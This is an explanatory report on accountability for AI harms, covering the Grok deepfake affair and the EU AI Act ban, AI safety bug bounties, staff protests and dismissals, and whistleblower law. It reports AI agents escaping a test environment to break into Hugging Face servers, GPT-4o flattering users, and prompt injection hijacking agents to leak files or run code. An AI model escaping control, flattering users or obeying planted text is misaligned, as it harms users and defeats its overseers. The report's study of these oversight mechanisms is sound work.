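Ofcom's investigation offers little to a woman shown in one of these images, because Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to remove. She has to report the image to X herself. UK adults can also get support from the Revenge Porn Helpline. The ICO's investigation addresses her complaint more directly, since it covers whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully, and data protection law covers her whether or not she has used Grok.

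### The EU's ban

The separate Grok app exposed a gap in British law. The Online Safety Act covers images that people share with each other, but often not images that a chatbot makes for one user in private. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app. In September it told platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes, but this also concerned sharing on platforms rather than private creation.

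Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from putting AI systems on the market that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits using such systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A general-purpose image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards, such as software that detects abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

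The outcry over Grok probably contributed to the ban. The Commission had proposed the amending law in November 2025, before the outcry, and the law also postponed the high-risk rules. In a May 2026 review, the Commission identified a possible gap in the rules on AI-generated abuse images, and the final law filled it, according to the think tank FPF. Many smaller "nudification" apps already existed, and legislators may have wanted to ban those anyway. The timing cannot show whether the ban would have passed without Grok, but the outcry gave legislators a prominent example during negotiations.

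Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule, because the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Vergnolle thinks this should have helped prevent the scandal. That is a strong criticism of how the act was enforced on X, where the images spread. The criticism is weaker for images that someone makes in a separate app and never posts, because a law on platforms has more difficulty reaching them. The new ban covers these images as soon as a system generates them.

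The ban may not cover everything people objected to in January. X's second restriction mentioned "revealing clothing such as bikinis", but the law refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini could humiliate her and still fall outside the ban. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and the guidelines could clarify what the ban covers.

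Enforcement will be uneven at first. Shortly before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). These gaps should matter less for Grok than for small nudification apps, because the amended act makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms. The AI Office also supervises systems that run on their own developer's general-purpose model, which should include the separate Grok app.

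A woman who finds that a system still produces such images can complain under Article 85 even if she has never used the system. A successful complaint could lead to a fine or force the developer to add safeguards. It would not remove copies of her picture that people have already shared, which she would still have to report to each platform.

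## Bug bounties and flaw reports for model behaviour

Someone who discovers that an AI system can do harm can also tell the developer privately, sometimes for payment. A flaw report is an outsider's documented account, sent to the developer, of harmful or unintended behaviour. The sender need not have been harmed. Many software companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of defects within a stated scope. A successful report can lead to a repair that protects every user, but any payment goes to the finder, not to people the flaw has already harmed.

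### How a bounty works

Suppose a researcher testing an AI agent finds that text planted in a web page can make the agent email its user's private files to a stranger. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, because the agent treats an attacker's text as instructions.

A researcher who finds a leak first checks the bounty's scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw the company will pay for. She then submits a report, usually through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, explaining what she did and what happened. Staff triage incoming reports, removing duplicates and anything outside the scope, and pass the rest to the right team. An engineer then tries to reproduce the leak. If the engineer succeeds, the company rates the flaw's severity, pays the researcher accordingly and repairs it. She can usually publish her findings only once the company agrees.

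This procedure suits ordinary software, where the same input normally produces the same result and an engineer can find the faulty code. A language model may respond differently each time, so an engineer may be unable to reproduce a flaw that was reported accurately. If the agent leaks the files in 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, the engineer needs 59 attempts. After the repair, the engineer would need another 59 attempts without a leak to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen below 5%.

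Severity is also harder to rate. A leaked password is a problem no matter who gets it, but an explanation of which medicines are dangerous together could help a nurse or a poisoner. And there may be no faulty code to fix, so the developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, both of which can have side effects.

OpenAI used to exclude model behaviour from its security bounty because, according to its rules, safety problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The rules directed people to a separate form, with no payment for reports.

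### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. It covers

- agents that an attacker's text hijacks, or that do other plausible and material harm;
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason; and
- ways to evade account controls, such as bans and limits on automated use.

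Leaked company secrets and evaded bans mainly harm OpenAI, so the part of the bounty that covers agents protects users most directly. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, are out of scope. So is objectionable content with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as rude language.

OpenAI may still reward reports of other flaws case by case if the flaws lead directly to user harm and the report proposes specific steps to fix them. A report in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become sycophantic would probably not have qualified, because it is hard to show that flattery led directly to a particular injury.

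A report of a hijacked agent qualifies only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is far too strict and that a single success might deserve a reward. The post wrongly applies the threshold to every kind of report, but its main objection is sound. An attack that works 5% of the time falls far below the threshold, but it would harm about 500 people if 10,000 people's agents read a page containing it.

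Rewarding a single success would be too lenient, because staff could not tell a real flaw from a fluke. The programme's detailed rules, which the post quotes, are more flexible than the announcement and accept attacks that work only some of the time if the impact is high and the researcher shows that the result was not a one-off. It is therefore unclear how OpenAI would treat the 5% attack.

A fixed threshold also takes many attempts to apply reliably. If the threshold is 50%, an attack that really works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of meeting it in ten attempts, and one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of missing it. With 100 attempts, both risks drop to 3% or less. Programmes would do better to ask for the measured success rate and the number of attempts, then weigh that rate together with the number of people exposed and the damage to each.

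OpenAI's bounty program for abuse and safety risks launched with a maximum reward of $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible flaw reported with recommended fixes (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). Its security bounty paid up to $100,000 at the time. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards, and an exceptional finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Researchers who could look for either kind of flaw have a strong financial reason to choose security.

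Typical payments in March were closer than the maximum amounts suggest. A few days after the launch, the safety bounty had rewarded two reports, with an average payment of $500, while the security bounty had rewarded 417 and had paid an average of $591 over the previous three months (Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). By about June, the safety bounty had rewarded six reports in total, and its recent average had fallen to $250, the minimum payment.

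According to the forum post, the most likely reason for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Other possible explanations are that few researchers knew about the programme or that OpenAI interpreted its scope narrowly. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected those that earned no reward.

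The post also dates the programme to July 2025, but the public programme began on 25 March 2026. The earlier date probably refers to a private bounty, since OpenAI opened applications to test its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse on 17 July 2025. If the total of six includes rewards from a private phase, fewer than six came from the public programme.

### What Google and Anthropic pay for

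Google's public AI bounty has a similar focus on agents and data but pays more. Its highest base reward is $20,000, which bonuses can raise to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google wants people to report offensive or false content through its products' feedback tools rather than the bounty, because the remedy is "long-term, model-wide safety training", as quoted in *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

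Anthropic likewise excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) from its public bounty, and gives an email address for reporting them. It pays for some jailbreaks through a separate programme for accepted applicants, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI (2026) turned its biological safety bounty into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

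| Programme | Pays for | Does not pay for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company information, evaded account controls; up to $7,500 | Jailbreaks and most objectionable content |
| OpenAI, private biological safety bounty | General ways around its biological safeguards; up to $50,000 | Problems unrelated to those safeguards |
| Google, public AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, data leaks, help with phishing, model theft; up to $30,000 | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other content problems |
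| Anthropic, public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
| Anthropic, private model safety bounty | General ways around its biological safeguards; up to $35,000 | Narrow jailbreaks and ordinary security flaws |

The private programmes show that a bounty can cover what a model writes if the company defines success in advance. Anthropic gives its testers a fixed set of questions and grades how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, so its staff don't have to decide from scratch whether each answer is harmful. A developer of hiring software could similarly test for discrimination by publishing pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and paying anyone who finds a consistent gap in the scores.

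DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for flaws in their models, according to a July 2025 comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

### The policies of 264 vendors

In a broader survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the flaw-reporting rules of 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as selling AI products. They found a way to report flaws at 64% of the companies, and 40% offered payment. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws, although 48% of companies that provide models did.

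The researchers sorted the companies into three profiles.

| Profile | Companies | What a researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Rules that address AI flaws, or a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | A way to report flaws, but no mention of AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | No channel at all, or an explicit refusal to accept AI reports |

The labels "restrictive" and "proactive" can mislead. Of the 103 restrictive companies, 96 had no channel that the researchers could find, and only seven refused AI reports. Many of the 96 may be young companies that have not yet published an email address. The proactive group included eight companies that sent AI problems to an unpaid channel. OpenAI was one of them, because the study predates its safety bounty.

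The study counts 48 companies that mention AI flaws, but the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53. The true share could therefore be 20%, which makes little difference to the overall result.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving these companies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. Nine companies accepted reports about ways to copy a model, and one excluded them. One company accepted reports about hallucinations, and six excluded them. Model theft and inputs designed to fool models accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

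This comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's false claim than a security flaw that a company quietly fixed. The count also does not measure how much harm each incident did. Still, the gap between 41% and 5% is probably too large for these biases to explain fully.

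Only five companies gave reproducibility as their reason for excluding AI flaws, while eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. More reliable ways to repeat a test would therefore not be enough to bring most content problems into scope. Companies would also have to accept that an insulting or false answer can be a defect even without a security breach.

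### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2021, Twitter ran a contest to find discrimination in the algorithm that cropped photos for previews. Users had noticed in September 2020 that the crops seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and had posted test images to show it. The results were unusually easy to reproduce, because anyone could upload the same photo and see how Twitter cropped it.

Twitter apologised and ran its own tests. In May 2021 it published results showing a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% departure in favour of women over men. That month it also began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped in its mobile apps.

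The contest took place in late July and early August, so it cannot have caused that change. The public complaints and Twitter's own analysis are much more plausible causes. Twitter gave contestants the cropping code and graded their entries partly on how serious the harm was and how many people it could affect. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the $3,500 first prize by showing that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entry showed that it favoured English text over Arabic.

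In about a week, the contestants found kinds of bias that Twitter's published tests, which covered race and gender, had not measured. This is good evidence that a bounty can find discrimination. Twitter had already stopped using the algorithm for most of the photos people complained about, so the contest is only weak evidence that a bounty leads to repairs.

### A report that led to a repair

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, provides a better example of a repair. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the agent run any code they chose. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor patched the flaw and published a security advisory about it, even though its reporting policy did not mention AI. Some of the 115 companies whose policies do not mention AI may therefore handle AI reports well.

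Cursor's flaw let an outsider run code on somebody else's computer, a consequence any security engineer would recognise. A developer can often limit this kind of damage without retraining the model, for instance by making the agent ask the user before it runs a command. The advisory is good evidence that Cursor closed this particular route, but it does not show that the underlying model became better at ignoring an attacker's instructions.

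Other reports have achieved less. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues told several companies about a weakness that their commercial language systems shared. They received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time.

Companies may respond even less often as the number of reports grows. In October 2026, Google paused reports of product vulnerabilities to its bounty for open-source software after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some described bugs that an AI model had made up. Engineers can often check a claim about ordinary software with one test. A similar rise in reports about model behaviour would be harder to handle if each report needed 59 attempts. Researchers could reduce the work by submitting a test that the company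 can run automatically, along with their own success rate.

### Legal protection and secrecy

A researcher who probes an AI system may break the company's terms of use, and in some cases computer crime law. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

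The wording of a safe harbour matters to people who test models. OpenAI's older rules extended it to research on model behaviour, even though the bounty did not pay for that research. The disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) replaced in May was less clear. It protected research that complied with the policy and invited people to report jailbreaks by email, but it excluded adversarial testing of models from its scope. A researcher who reported a jailbreak could not be sure that the policy protected the way she had found it. Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether she had acted in good faith.

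A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If an agent damages another company's website during a test, that company can still sue. A developer also cannot exempt anyone from criminal law, so outsiders cannot legally check whether Grok still produces sexual images of children.

Researchers usually have to keep their findings private for a time in return for protection or payment. OpenAI's older security rules required them to wait for permission to publish, which the company aimed to give within 90 days. Anthropic's former policy also made them wait, but acknowledged their right to publish eventually.

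The private bounties are much stricter about disclosure. Participants in Anthropic's model safety programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can reveal that they took part, but cannot describe any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's 2025 biological safety bounty also placed all findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement.

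There is a good reason to keep secret a working method for getting dangerous biological information from a model. But the nondisclosure agreements also stop researchers from telling the public that a company ignored their report or fixed the flaw badly. Researchers who sign them can't put public pressure on the company, the way users did when GPT-4o began flattering them, and have to rely on its staff to act.

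Companies could publish the less sensitive details of a model flaw without revealing the method. OpenAI (2025) already assigns public catalogue numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders report in its products, and publishes a record of them. A similar entry for a model flaw could give the date of the report, the general type of harm, how often the method worked before and after the repair, and whether the company changed the model, a filter or the surrounding software.

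## Employees who object: protests, dismissals and whistleblower law

Employees may know about problems that outside researchers can't detect from the product, such as a failed safety test or a release date that managers set before the testers had finished. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users before the company released it. Employees who object can protest inside the company, resign, or become whistleblowers by reporting wrongdoing or danger to management, an authority or the public. They risk more than a user who signs a petition, since the company pays their salary and often gives them shares.

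### Google's contracts with the Pentagon and Israel

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017, uses software to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, but most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

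The protest almost certainly caused this decision. Greene told the same meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the news site Gizmodo. Six days later Google published principles for its use of AI, which ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

Google still completed its contract, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir. The protest therefore ended one developer's involvement but not the use of the system. The new rule was also temporary, since Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

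In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing, including AI tools. Some workers at both companies objected that Israel's military could use these services against Palestinians. In April 2024, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract and, within roughly a week, dismissed about 50 employees. It said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

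The two contracts differ less in value than they appear to. Nimbus's $1.2 billion covers two companies over an initial seven years, or about $170 million a year combined. Google staff had hoped Maven would eventually bring in $250 million a year, according to internal emails that journalists obtained in 2018.

The contract terms probably mattered more. Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the Nimbus agreement bars Google and Amazon from cutting off or restricting Israel's use of the services, so leaving early could have meant a lawsuit. Google also had less to fear from its staff by 2024. Thousands had signed the Maven letter when technology companies were competing hard for AI specialists. The sit-ins involved dozens of people and came a year after Google had announced 12,000 job cuts. Two cases are too few to establish which difference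 was decisive.

Microsoft partly gave way in a similar dispute. In September 2025 it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft thanked the newspaper but not the protesting employees, several of whom it had dismissed. The reporting gave Microsoft evidence that a customer had broken its terms of service, so the company could act without taking a side in the war.

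### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). William Saunders, another former researcher, later told a Senate committee that people who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, according to the local news organisation SF Public Press.

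The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Within about a week, Sam Altman had apologised, and OpenAI had promised not to take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the clause. The reversal came so soon after the press coverage that the coverage clearly caused it. The reversal changed employment terms rather than any model, but it made it easier for former staff to speak about models.

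In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism; and
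- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied to the letter by saying that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Both predated the letter, so neither was a concession to the signatories, although VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that OpenAI had announced the committee only a week earlier. The letter did not visibly change a model or a release. It probably had more influence on legislators, who heard from Saunders and other former insiders at a hearing that September.

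### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni, and Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact.

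According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not specify what the information was.

The three researchers each describe a different episode. Korbak said OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working on a commitment between AI companies to keep models' reasoning understandable to people. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The last two accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to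 police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers. The commentary points out that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers two days after signing a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time. They argue that if conduct that was normal one month becomes a reason for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They also deny being the source of a press leak.

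In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that his alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment.

Both sides could be partly right about the October dismissals, because staff may have routinely shared material with evaluators in ways that the written policy did not allow. The policy and the messages the three sent would help settle this. It would be even more useful to know how OpenAI treated colleagues who had shared similar material but raised fewer concerns. So far, the only known effect is that the three lost their jobs. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI changed a model or a release because of what they said, and their dismissal may have made others more cautious.

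An earlier dismissal shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but OpenAI might have fired her at the same time over a genuine complaint.

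### Objections to releasing new models

In July 2026, senior staff at several AI companies urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September after four months, gave up his shares and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, including a select committee on AI and a pause in advanced AI development. House Republican leaders showed little sign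 of urgency, and one senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong. His resignation quickly drew attention to the risks, but it did not force Anthropic to change anything.

By November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits first. The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff or most of it.

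OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's first point, since the agents were running on models OpenAI had not released.

Anthropic also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. This is the most concrete change in any of these disputes over models, but the company did not say that employees' objections had caused it. Security staff might have recommended the delay as part of their normal work. Employees would still have influenced the decision, but the public seldom hears about such influence when it works smoothly. Public disputes therefore probably make employees look less effective than they are.

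### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an engineer finds a security flaw in the test environment for a powerful model, and her manager decides to run the test anyway. She believes the model could escape and attack other companies' computers. If she warns a government agency and the company fires her, she may have no legal protection, because running a model in a badly secured test environment may not be illegal.

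The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, one federal act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only by government employees. Other federal laws protect private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. California's general law works this way, according to a California Senate committee's analysis. New York is an exception and also protects reports of danger.

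The same gap in whistleblower law affected the signatories of the Right to Warn letter, since the risks they feared were mostly not illegal. Employees could more easily complain to a regulator about OpenAI's exit agreements, which restricted what they could say, than about the risks themselves. This is because US securities rules forbid companies to stop staff from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate the agreements.

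Workers in some other industries have broader protection. SF Public Press points out that aviation, rail and vehicle workers in the US are protected when they report safety hazards, whether or not anyone has broken a law. California gives similar protection to healthcare workers who report unsafe conditions.

### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers in January 2026, though other companies have probably passed the threshold since then with newer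 models.

The law protects whistleblowers in two ways. First, it turns some safety promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not make materially misleading statements about those risks. California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct, so that protection now covers any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of these rules. If the engineer's company had promised in its plan to test such models only in secure environments, she would be protected if she reported that it had broken the promise.

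The second protection applies even if nobody has broken a law, but only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. One example of such an incident is losing control of a model, resulting in injury. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are likely to qualify. On a narrow reading, though, only the team that deals with catastrophic risks would. Contractors do not qualify, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

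A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also

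- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude most of the harms that people object to in deployed AI systems. An employee who warned that a flattering chatbot was worsening thousands of users' mental illness would not qualify, because the injuries would occur in separate incidents and the chatbot would not be doing any of the three listed things. An employee who found that a model discriminated against job applicants would not qualify either. The escape that the engineer fears is the right kind of danger, but she would need reason to think that it could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

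A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, does not mention journalists, the public or outside evaluators. LawAI is unsure whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Even if OpenAI did punish Korbak in the October dismissals for what he told METR, this section would probably not protect those conversations. Concerns he raised with his managers might have qualified.

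Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company, and must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This makes it harder for directors to say that nobody told them, which was a defence in the Robodebt inquiry, where a manager had not read the legal advice.

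Anonymity may be hard to maintain. If only five people knew about the hole in the test environment, a detailed report would almost identify its author, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company to look for her. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. An employee who sincerely reports a weakly supported suspicion could therefore have no claim under this section of the law if the company identified and dismissed her.

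If she does qualify and sues, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps in cases such as Beiermeister's, where the employer gives a different reason for the dismissal. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and it considers whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

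The financial penalties are much weaker. California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is about ten minutes' income for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Other violations of SB 53 can bring penalties of up to $1 million. LawAI says a whistleblower who sues could also get damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over what employees can claim.

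A protected report may not lead to any action on the model. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger breaks no law. An employee could keep her job and convince the state's lawyers that a model is dangerous, and the company could still release it.

### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 gave whistleblower protection to contractors, board members and every employee. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, amendments limited the new protection to covered employees and narrowed what they could report. When SF Public Press asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, to explain the late changes, he said he could not recall the details. Asked later who had been involved, a spokesperson for his office said they were unable to answer. A California Assembly committee's analysis does say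 that legislators narrowed other parts of the bill, such as a requirement for independent audits, to address opponents' concerns.

The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but said the narrower scope threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy objected that employees could not prove in advance that a risk would cause enough damage.

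The law is less demanding than that, since an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. SF Public Press also exaggerates when its comparison with other laws lists AI workers as unprotected before harm occurs. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, as the article says elsewhere, and any employee can report a broken safety plan. But Rosenberg is right that the threshold will discourage people from reporting. An engineer can often tell that a safeguard is inadequate without being able to estimate whether its failure would injure 20 people or 200.

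Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and that companies also worried about their trade secrets. Wiener called the law a bold step because it protects reports about practices that may not be illegal. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* reports that experts considered the law a crucial step despite its limits, although the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig would have preferred a good-faith standard throughout.

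The trade-secret argument is a better reason to limit who can receive a report than to limit who can make one. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, and individual reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, according to the law firm Sidley. A contractor who told the attorney general about a failed safety test would therefore reveal little to competitors. Protecting contractors would give the state more reports to investigate, some of them unfounded, but it could screen them and still protect contractors.

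A stronger defence is that SB 53 was a politically feasible start, since California's governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the law should produce evidence for later rules, and notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York lawmakers kept the state's existing whistleblower standard, which covers any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and has no 50-person threshold.

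### The EU's rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects many more people than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former employees, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true.

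A worker can report inside the company or go directly to an authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The directive also protects people who go public if they have reported to an authority and received no appropriate response in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if an authority is unlikely to act or reporting to one would expose them to retaliation. This protection comes close to the last demand of the Right to Warn letter. An employer that punishes someone who made a report must prove that it had other grounds.

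Like California's general law, the directive mainly covers breaches, but it also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. The AI Act makes more conduct a breach, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In Europe the engineer could argue that running the test in a leaky environment broke this duty, without having to show that 50 people might be hurt.

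The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can send documents in any official EU language through an encrypted system, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Article 87 took effect more than eight months later, and until then some people who used the tool had no clear protection against retaliation. The Commission responded that anonymity protected them in practice, and that other EU rules, such as those on product safety, already covered some reports.

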